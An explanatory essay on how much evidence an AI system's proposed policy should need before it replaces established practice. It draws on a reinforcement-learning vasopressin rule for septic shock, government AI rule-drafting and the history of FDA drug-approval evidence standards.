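# How Much Evidence an AI System's Proposal Needs Before It Replaces Established Practice

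## The decision and its two possible errors

An AI-generated policy is a rule that an AI system proposes for how an institution should act. It might set the dose of a drug, the order in which an emergency department sees patients, or the text of a safety regulation. The institution's established practice is the way it already handles these cases, whether or not anyone has tested it. When a proposal departs from established practice, someone has to decide whether to adopt it, reject it, or test it first. The evidence bar is the strength and kind of evidence that this person requires before the proposal replaces established practice.

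One such proposal is a treatment rule for septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors raise it with the drug norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody has settled when they should. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions maximise a numerical reward. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Where treatment matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. No doctor had yet treated anyone by the rule, and the researchers asked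 for randomised trials before bedside use.

In government, AI proposals arrive as text. The US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini model draft federal rules, ProPublica reported in January 2026 from agency records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". Gemini's draft is a proposal if an official types in a topic and takes what comes back, but not if the official has already decided what the rule should require and uses Gemini only to word it. The presenter at a staff demonstration in December 2025 typed in a topic and took the result, though one attendee recalled that the document lacked the actual regulatory text.

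### Advice and binding rules

How much evidence a proposal needs depends partly on whether people may ignore it. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho are comparing two thresholds for starting vasopressin, both based on the patient's dose of other blood-pressure drugs. One threshold is a quarter of the other. Under the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, each patient's doctors can depart from their hospital's threshold if they think it doesn't suit the patient, so a bad recommendation does harm only if a doctor follows it. A regulation with the force of law has no such check once it takes effect.

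The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, makes a similar distinction for software. It has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations a clinician can review independently, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*.

In practice, advice works as a rule when people approve it without the time or knowledge to check it, and it then needs the evidence that a rule would need. Staff at the Transportation Department demonstration remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and one of them took the remaining human job to be proofreading. How often people depart from a recommendation, and whether they have good reasons when they do, is a better guide than its label to whether it is advice or a rule.

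### Four outcomes

An institution deciding whether to replace established practice with an AI system's proposal can make two errors. It can adopt a proposal that is not better than established practice, or it can fail to adopt one that is.

| | The proposal is better | The proposal is no better, or is worse |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution adopts it** | Correct adoption | False adoption (Type I error) |
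| **The institution rejects or delays it** | False rejection (Type II error) | Correct rejection |

False adoption includes adopting a harmless new rule that requires money and retraining but makes no difference to anyone. False rejection includes delaying a better proposal, because everyone who stays on the old rule during testing goes without the benefit. Provisional adoption tries to reduce that loss. The institution adopts the proposal on incomplete evidence, accepts a duty to complete the evidence, and sets a date or trigger for ending the arrangement.

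People can make either error even when they are careful. With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard means accepting fewer bad proposals but rejecting more good ones. Only more or better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

### The hospital example

In this invented example, a hospital network treats 100,000 patients a year for a serious condition, and 5.0% of them die under its present treatment rule. An AI system proposes a new rule that would lower the death rate to 4.5% if it works and raise it to 5.25% if it doesn't. The network's board does not know whether the new rule works.

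The failed version of the rule does harm because a rule that departs from practice can steer patients away from treatment that was helping them. A real proposal could result in any death rate within a range, including exactly 5.0%, but using only two values keeps the arithmetic short. Both values are so close to the present death rate that a doctor on one ward would never notice the change, so the board would not learn from ordinary experience that it had chosen wrongly.

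### What a test can show

A randomised trial assigns patients, or whole hospitals, at random to follow either the new rule or the old one. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in the rule they follow, so a difference in deaths is evidence about the rule. A pivotal trial is a controlled trial designed to provide the main evidence for the approval decision.

Past records give no such assurance because of confounding, in which something else about the patients affects both the treatment they get and how they fare. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, give a clear example from a Boston hospital's records. Among patients whose doctors added vasopressin early, 53.8% died in hospital, against 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. The doctors had added vasopressin for sicker patients, who already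 needed more than twice the dose of blood-pressure drugs, so these figures alone don't show that it caused harm. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the estimated gap in deaths within 14 days was 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that covered both benefit and harm.

Kalimouttou and colleagues drew on the same Boston database, among others, and their result favours vasopressin. They used off-policy evaluation, estimating from past records how a rule would have performed had people followed it, and adjusted for the differences they could see. By their calculation, a hidden factor could explain away the whole benefit only if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by more than 45%. In *ABC’S of AI*, a critique for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) regard that as moderate protection at best, because the data left out the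 patients' antibiotics and whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control, both of which matter a great deal in sepsis. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak grounds for changing the treatment of more than half of all such patients.

Even a randomised trial can give the wrong answer by chance, and two numbers describe how often. The significance level is the chance that a test passes a proposal that has no benefit. Drug trials conventionally set it at 2.5%, one-sided, which counts only chance results that favour the drug. The FDA calls this the "widely accepted standard", in guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, and adds that wrongly concluding that a drug works is "of primary concern" to it. The convention limits false adoption, while false rejection depends on power, the chance that a test passes a proposal that has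 a benefit of a stated size. Power rises with the number of patients and the size of the benefit, so a trial big enough to detect a halving of deaths could easily miss a fall in the death rate from 5.0% to 4.5%.

The chance that a proposal which passed its test is worthless depends not only on the 2.5% but also on the prior probability, which is how likely the proposal was to work before the test. People often mistake the 2.5% itself for that chance. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) treats the prior more generally, as a probability distribution over the possible sizes of an effect. Updating the prior with the study's data gives a posterior distribution, which describes the state of knowledge after the study.

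Murray and colleagues reason this way about the vasopressin rule, though without the formulas. Combined, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs had found about 5% fewer deaths, with a margin of error that included no effect. The benefit estimated from the records was larger than those trials would suggest, so Murray and colleagues advise caution. However, the trials mostly tested whether the drug helps, while the AI system's rule concerns when to start it. The trials therefore lower the prior probability that the rule works but don't settle whether it does.

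An endpoint is the outcome used to judge success in a trial. A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in its place because people expect it to predict the outcome that matters. For example, a cancer trial may record whether a tumour shrinks, which takes less time than waiting to see whether the patient goes into remission. With an AI-generated policy, the substitution can happen earlier, in the goal that developers give the software. The reward for the vasopressin rule subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues point out that small rewards like this recur hour after hour and can add up to more than the penalty for death. In the hospital example, the endpoint is death, so this problem does not arise.

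### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulators have long chosen between new treatments and existing practice. US law has required manufacturers to prove their drugs are safe since 1938, and a 1962 amendment also required them to prove the drugs work. A company first applies for permission to test its drug in people, submitting animal data and a study design. It then runs increasingly large trials over three or four phases and sends the results to the FDA, whose staff analyse the evidence independently. They can approve the drug, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a further trial.

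This process leaves an unusually full public record. Companies must report trial data to a public database, although the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, finds enforcement inconsistent. The FDA publishes its own reviews. Once a drug is on the market, its manufacturer has 15 days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. For AI-generated policies, this kind of reporting would be part of what can be called post-adoption surveillance, the systematic measurement of benefit and harm once a proposal is in use. A historian can therefore compare what the regulator knew when it decided on each drug with what later happened to patients, which is possible for few other institutions that replace old practices with new ones.

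The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines how much of this carries over to AI. It grew out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. The institute considers "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks the drug model transfers best to a particular application, where someone can state what the product is for and check whether it does it, and transfers badly to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the uses in advance. An AI-generated policy is an application in this sense, since it is a stated rule for a stated group of people, so the drug model should suit it fairly well. The institute also warns that testing AI is harder than testing drugs, because a system that performs well under controlled conditions may fail in ordinary use.

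The comparison also weakens because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, which is why the institute calls a drug a "fixed object", whereas developers update AI models. A hospital's tool may even run on another company's model that changes without the hospital's involvement. The FDA has no settled answer to this. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reported in August that the agency was consulting on medical devices that use generative AI. According to DHInsights, the agency asked what should happen when nobody can fully specify a tool's future modifications at the time of testing. The problem is smaller for a dosing rule that an AI system wrote once and the hospital printed on a card, because the rule stays the same. It is larger when the hospital asks a live model what to do for each patient, because a trial of last year's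 model may provide little evidence about this year's.

A patient can also refuse a drug, a doctor can decline to prescribe it, and an insurer can decline to pay. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence when the regulator's review is too lax. It distinguishes the "users" of an AI system, the organisations that buy it, from its "subjects", the people they use it on, who often do not know about it and cannot opt out. A public rule on gas pipelines binds everyone who lives near one, which raises questions of consent and legitimacy as well as evidence. Patients have less power to refuse a drug in intensive care, where those in shock can seldom choose between treatments. The Utah and Idaho trial enrols every adult with septic shock at its hospitals.

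Finally, a drug regulator judges products that outsiders made and want to sell. Company fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, but the reviewers did not invent the drug. But a hospital network that built its own treatment model, or a department whose leaders have announced that they will be first to draft rules with AI, is judging its own tool and has a stake in the answer. Outside the department, a White House office reviews draft rules, and courts can strike down final rules if someone sues. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), points out that anyone who wants to challenge a rule over an agency's improper use of AI must first know that AI drafted it, and US agencies do not disclose which rules AI drafted.

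## How drug regulators set and moved their evidence bar

Until 1938, a company in the United States could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would take. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and did not test the mixture. The product killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The company had used the ingredients it claimed, and its only offence, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

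By then, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had sat in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that legislators had already resolved most of their disagreements about the bill, so the deaths hastened the new standard more than they created it. From 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could go ahead. The law didn't require evidence that the drug worked, so a harmless pill with no effect could meet the standard.

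### Proof that a drug works

The bar next rose after another disaster, which the 1938 law had largely kept out of the United States. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American applicant for better evidence of safety, and the company withdrew its application in 1962.

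Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill that grew out of hearings about high prices. Congress passed a version of it in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. The law's main requirement was that companies show their drugs worked, which had little to do with birth defects. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency didn't respond. The law also made the FDA go back and review the drugs it had let through since 1938.

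The new standard was "substantial evidence", which the law defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence had to allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug had the effect its label claimed. The definition is still in force, and the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, quotes it in full. An investigation has to separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation", so a doctor's impression that patients have improved no longer counts for much. The investigation needs a control group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, a reliable measure of the outcome and a sound analysis. It usually also needs blinding, which means keeping patients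 and staff from knowing who receives the drug.

The law did not require a new drug to be better than existing treatment. A company could win approval by showing that its drug worked better than a placebo, even if it worked less well than a medicine already in pharmacies. This part of the standard is too weak for an institution that wants to replace its established practice. If the hospital board learned only that the AI system's rule was better than no treatment, it would still not know whether to replace its current rule.

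### What a second trial buys

The law uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA took to mean that a company should normally run more than one. Statisticians call this the two-trials rule. According to *Optimal Weighted Tests for Replication Studies and the 'Two-Trials Rule'*, a company usually satisfies it by running two independent trials that each reach statistical significance at the one-sided 2.5% level.

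A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one such trial, or 1 in 40. To pass two it has to be lucky twice, and if the trials are independent the chances multiply:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, which is 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600.

Requiring two successful trials also increases the chance of rejecting a drug that works. If each trial has 90% power, such a drug has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of passing both, so the chance of a false rejection rises from 10% with one trial to 19% with two.

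The value of the extra protection depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. Suppose companies bring 1,000 drugs to their final trials and only 50 of them work. The table compares three standards. The last is a single trial that has as many patients as the two separate trials combined and must reach the 0.0625% level.

| Standard | Working drugs that pass (of 50) | Useless drugs that pass (of 950) | Share of passing drugs that are useless |
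|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2.5% | 45 | 24 | 35% |
| Two trials, each at 2.5% | 41 | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| One trial of double size at 0.0625% | 46 | 0.6 | 1.3% |

With candidates this poor, about a third of the drugs that pass a single ordinary trial do nothing. Requiring two trials screens out nearly all of those but also rejects four or five good drugs. The double-sized trial is just as strict and rejects fewer good ones. If chance were the only source of error, there would be no reason to split the patients between two trials.

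The better reason for a second trial is that it can catch mistakes in the design of the first, but an identical trial is badly suited to that. Suppose a drug has a noticeable side effect, and the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who feel the side effect guess that they are on the drug and may try harder. A second trial of the same design would reproduce the error. The 0.0625% figure assumes that a useless drug can pass only by luck, but this one could pass mainly because patients who guessed they were on it tried harder.

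For this reason the FDA thinks two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones. It gives the example of a drug for type 2 diabetes, where one trial could enrol patients who manage the disease by diet and exercise alone and the other patients who already take two or three medicines. A flaw in one trial is then less likely to affect the other, and the two together cover more of the people who will take the drug.

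The hospital network could make the same kind of mistake. Its trial of the AI system's rule might count only deaths in hospital, and the rule might happen to move dying patients to hospices sooner. Both the trial and an exact repeat would then show a fall in deaths. A second trial that counted every death within 90 days, wherever it happened, would expose the error.

### AIDS and the 1997 law

Until the 1980s, pressure to change the evidence bar had come mostly from people harmed by drugs they took. People with AIDS were dying with almost no treatment available, and they argued that the testing itself was causing deaths. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators organised by ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the agency published rules for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating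 diseases. It had already been preparing these rules before the protest.

Under those rules, the FDA consults companies early so that a well-designed trial in the middle phase of testing can supply enough evidence for approval. The agency also uses judgment in applying the standard of proof, especially where patients have no satisfactory alternative. A disease counts as life-threatening if it is likely to kill unless its course is interrupted, or if it can be fatal and its trials measure survival. Septic shock, for example, would qualify. The rules did not change the legal standard or specify how much less certainty the FDA would accept. In 1992 the agency went further with accelerated approval, which can be based on a surrogate endpoint.

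In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence so that the FDA may accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", if it judges them sufficient. The change was smaller than it looks, because the FDA had already accepted a single large trial across many hospitals in particular circumstances. The law firm AGG, in *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation*, describes the amendment as Congress confirming the agency's reading of the law. In a notice in the Federal Register (1998), the FDA called it a discretionary exception to "the general requirement" of more than one trial. A company that wanted to rely on one trial still had to explain why it shouldn't need a second. Congress also left the FDA to decide what counted as confirmatory evidence.

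### From exception to common practice

Over the next two decades, exceptions to the two-trial standard became common. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* covers 273 new drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. It finds that later approvals relied on fewer pivotal trials, which were longer but less rigorously designed. The share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017.

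Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, counted the trials that the FDA's approval documents relied on for each novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. The share of drugs with three or more trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% had just one. A single trial became the most common basis for approval in 2017 and remained so through 2024. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, found that 19 of the 46 approvals in 2017 (41%) relied on one trial.

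The decline is clear, but it was probably less steep than these figures suggest. In 2016 the FDA approved only 22 novel drugs, so that year is an unreliable baseline. Narayan and colleagues also counted closely related studies that the agency cited in its reasoning, which makes their starting figure hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that only about half of approvals in 2015–2017 had at least two pivotal trials.

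Their yearly averages, which drop from 3.41 trials per approval to 1.39, deserve the least weight because they seem to count a drug once for every study registered on it, so heavily studied drugs dominate. The reported average for 2023 is 2.49, but it falls to 1.85 without one diabetes drug that had nine trials. The FDA approved 55 novel drugs that year, so in a plain average that drug would add only about 0.13.

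The counts also can't show why the number fell or whether patients were harmed. One reason may be that more of the new drugs treat cancers and rare diseases, for which companies often run one trial. Narayan and colleagues are tracking later safety warnings and withdrawals, but say it is too early to tell whether patients now face greater risk. They found that drug companies sponsored a growing share of the studies registered on newly approved drugs, from 44.6% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4% for those approved in 2024. When a company sponsors a drug's only trial, no independent group has repeated it.

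### The 2026 default

In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). This was already common practice, and the announcement made it official.

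The law had allowed the FDA to accept a single trial since 1997. But as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *One and Done*, a company used to have to persuade the agency that a second trial was unnecessary or infeasible. Under the new default, one trial is the starting point, and the agency decides when to ask for another.

Prasad and Makary accept the two-trial arithmetic, but they think it describes companies testing inert substances with no idea whether they will work. Companies now often know what a drug does in the body before they start a large trial, and they can check whether it has hit its target. Prasad and Makary think this evidence can replace a second trial.

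Their argument holds if enough of the candidate drugs work. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs in the earlier example worked, instead of 50, one ordinary trial of each would pass 450 of them along with about 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the passing drugs would be useless. But they don't estimate how often drugs that reach a pivotal trial work.

Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Its effect was so large that national statistics showed a fall in deaths from the disease. Imatinib is a good argument for quickly approving drugs with very large effects, but most decisions concern smaller effects, such as the one in the hospital example, which only a large and careful comparison would reveal. The blood counts used to approve imatinib were also a surrogate endpoint, which Prasad and Makary themselves list among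 the reasons for asking for a second trial. Their other reasons include a vague or nonspecific mechanism of action and a weakness in the first trial. By that standard, an AI-generated policy with no explanation of why it should work would be a candidate for two trials.

They also argue that counting trials distracts from the quality of each one. If a company compares its drug with an outdated treatment or chooses its analysis after seeing the data, three or four trials can all give misleading results. They expect FDA reviewers to look harder at a trial's design when there is only one to assess. That seems right, but the agency was free to demand two good trials.

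Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and Gibson Dunn estimated that a second one costs $50 million to $500 million and takes two to four years. Those figures look high beside *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 paper on drugs for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which gives a median trial cost of about $19 million, with the middle half of trials between $12 million and $33 million. The delay may be more serious than the expense, since delaying a drug that works is a form of false rejection.

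### What the critics said

Several critics objected mainly to how the policy came about, rather than to the policy itself. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for explaining the data behind the decision and who had been consulted. He thought the announcement would make the agency less predictable and so discourage the investment it was supposed to attract. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly headed the FDA's drug centre, gave the policy and the way it became public as one of his reasons for leaving the agency.

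Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was more favourable. He told Al-Faruque that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence, and he found the other factors in the article reasonable, but he wanted far more detail. He added that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria of the two-trial approach, like the double-sized trial in the table. "One trial" can also mean an ordinary trial that just reaches 2.5%, which is a much weaker basis for approval.

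The scientific objection to approving a drug on one trial is that a second trial provides replication, which Narayan and colleagues call a core scientific principle. Many drugs with a convincing mechanism have failed when tested in patients. *From Signal to Certainty* argues that COPD drugs need more than one trial, but accepts that a flexible standard may be better than a rigid two-trial rule, provided that companies make up for the missing evidence after approval and regulators enforce the companies' promises to do so.

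A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* supposes that a supply failure, such as a batch of the drug getting too warm, has a 4% chance of ruining any given trial. If failures are independent, the chance of ruining both of two trials is 0.16%, so relying on one trial makes ending up with no sound data 25 times as likely. The 4% is an assumption, but a second trial would greatly reduce any small risk of this kind. The hospital network would run the same risk if it based its decision on one trial, because a software fault could corrupt the records.

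According to BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), the "surge in drug development" that the two officials predicted is unlikely. The article compares the officials to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life.

### The draft guidance of June 2026

The FDA supplied some of the missing detail in June 2026, when it published the draft guidance that quotes the 1962 definition. The draft still allows sponsors to use more than one trial, and it describes two ways to win approval with a single trial. The choice between them depends on how much is already known about the drug.

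One ordinary adequate and well-controlled trial can be enough if there is already strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects that evidence to come from other adequate and well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or at a different stage of the same cancer. It can also come from trials of other approved drugs that work in the same way, and the support is stronger if those drugs have had consistent effects on similar outcomes.

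If no such evidence exists, the one trial has to be "highly persuasive". Early-phase evidence, such as support for the drug's mechanism and dose, may then be enough to confirm it. The FDA typically expects a highly persuasive trial to meet these conditions:

- It enrols a broad range of patients at several sites, including enough in the United States, and compares the drug with the current standard of care.
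- It measures something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, and has enough power to show an effect convincingly.
- Its main result is convincing both statistically and medically, given the size of the benefit and the uncertainty around it.
- Other outcomes, which the company named in advance, support the main one. A heart drug might reduce both heart attacks and strokes.
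- The results largely hold across important groups of patients, such as those of different ages or at different stages of the disease.
- The researchers followed patients thoroughly and lost little data, and the result survives reasonable changes to their assumptions.

The requirement to compare the drug with current care partly fills the gap that the 1962 law left, at least for companies that rely on a trial of this kind. Most of the list would apply directly to a trial of the AI system's treatment rule. The FDA also accepts that even a small effect on survival can matter, which would include a fall in deaths of half a percentage point.

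The statistical advice departs further from past practice. The FDA writes that the right significance level for a highly persuasive trial depends on the prior probability that the drug works. When that probability is low, perhaps because the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood, a single trial at the 2.5% level may let through too many ineffective drugs, as it did in the table of 1,000 drugs. The agency may therefore demand a stricter level for such drugs. It gives no formula or examples, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), suggested that companies use the public consultation to ask for some.

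The level can also go up, which makes a trial easier to pass. The FDA is willing to accept somewhat more uncertainty in critical settings because it also weighs "the risk of rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy". It considers together how severe the disease is, how rare it is and whether patients have other treatments. A rare, fatal disease with no treatment justifies more flexibility than a rare but milder one with several. The agency cites the 1988 rules as precedent and notes that patients and carers have told it they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access.

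Besides allowing a looser significance level, the FDA may accept a comparison with patients outside the trial, or an outcome that is less direct or harder to measure. It may also accept weaker confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory proof that a drug corrects the single genetic defect behind a disease, or records showing how soon untreated patients die. Every drug must still meet the legal standard of substantial evidence.

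An unproven drug for a fatal, poorly understood disease calls for a stricter test because it will probably fail, but also for a looser one because patients have no other treatment and delay harms them. The FDA leaves the balance to discussion with the company before the trial starts. An institution that judges its own AI system's proposals has no outside party to discuss this with, so it has more reason to write down its standard in advance.

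The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. Public comments closed on September 22. By then, both men behind the February announcement had left office or were about to, and on December 3 Clinical Supply Leader referred to each by his former title. The FDA had announced the February default in a journal article, and Gibson Dunn warned companies that the agency could reverse it at any time without a formal process.

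European regulators have changed their standard less. According to Clinical Supply Leader, the European Medicines Agency has accepted applications with a single trial since 2001, but only if the trial is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is considerably stronger than usual. In September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company that plans a single trial for both the US and Europe therefore has to meet the stricter European condition.

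## What waiting and haste have cost

From 1957 to 1961, drug companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before) in the United States. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counts 93 in the five years after the 1962 law and 76 in the next five. The new standard was working as intended if the missing drugs were mostly useless, but it left sick people without treatment if many of them would have worked.

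Since the early 1970s, economists and doctors have tried to measure the harm from the FDA approving drugs too slowly. Others have tried to measure the harm from drugs it approved too quickly. All of them had to estimate what would have happened under a different standard, and their answers depend heavily on how they made that estimate.

### The drug lag

Critics of the 1962 law complained of a "drug lag", the delay before a medicine on sale abroad reached American patients. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, measured it by comparing the drugs that companies had introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found the United States well behind. His work is one of the cases that the political scientist David Seidman describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

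Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs that Americans lacked to see whether having them would have been a benefit. He generally concluded that they should have been available. He also found in a survey that British doctors considered these drugs important, while American doctors had mostly not heard of them. Britain had suffered more adverse reactions, but he judged the extra harm small and thought that the United States had "on balance, lost more than it has gained" from its caution.

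This method is weak because it involves judging drugs whose harms have had little time to appear. Practolol, one of the drugs in the dispute, was a heart medicine available in Britain but not in the United States. It affected the lungs less than the similar drug that Americans could get, so it suited some patients with asthma. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew the tablets in Britain because they had damaged patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them. American patients had avoided this harm because they did not have the drug, but they had also gone without its benefit.

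The FDA at first denied there was a lag. In 1973 one of its officials told a Senate hearing that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans had no good alternative. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, since the FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standard for approval. A year later the head of the agency's drug bureau withdrew the claim and conceded that the law's standards made some lag inevitable.

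Some of the delay had little to do with the law. One reluctant official can delay an institution as much as a high evidence bar can. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that this was because of a single reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago school economist, tried to estimate the total effect of the 1962 law. He first asked how much money people had been wasting on ineffective drugs. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, demand for a new drug would have started high and fallen as they learned from experience. He found little difference between demand for new drugs soon after launch and demand four years later, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

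He then estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model in which the number of new drugs followed the size of the market after a delay. He used the model to predict the number of new drugs after 1962 and attributed the entire shortfall from that prediction to the law.

Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have spent on useless drugs. He put their losses at $300 million to $400 million a year from new drugs and information they no longer received, plus $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. He was less sure about safety, where he had little evidence, but he suspected that the country would be better off risking more disasters like thalidomide to get major advances sooner.

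Peltzman's estimate of waste assumes that doctors find out when a drug doesn't work. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who questioned him at the 1973 hearings, cited a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should rarely use it. If an illness usually clears up by itself, most patients will recover on a useless drug, so their doctor has no reason to stop prescribing it.

The other half of the estimate attributes every change after 1962 to the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the hearings that thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies warier of developing them. He said the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Chemists may also have made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate regardless of the law.

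Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from these other causes, which should have affected British companies too. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

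| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, the American figure fell by a factor of 5.9 and the British figure by a factor of 2.8. The ratio of these factors suggests that something specific to the United States roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Using fuller models, the researchers estimated the law's effect at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise in cost. The British figure also fell faster after 1970, about when Britain began to require proof that drugs worked.

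This is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it probably understates the effect, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and so bore some of the cost of American rules. However, the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962, and they counted new drugs without measuring their effects on patients. Their work shows that requiring proof made drugs much more expensive to develop, but not whether patients were worse off.

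### Faster review under user fees

Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees that help it employ more reviewers. In return, the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline, usually six to ten months after submission. This let researchers study the opposite change, from slower decisions to faster ones.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner the fees had brought drugs to market and what the extra sales were worth. They put the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, which is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year. They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted in the same period and later withdrew for safety reasons. They calculated that even if faster review caused all of that harm, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life.

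The years of life on the benefit side were converted from dollars, not counted from patients who lived longer because a drug arrived early. A method that values a drug by its sales also counts a harmful drug's sales as a benefit until doctors learn of the harm.

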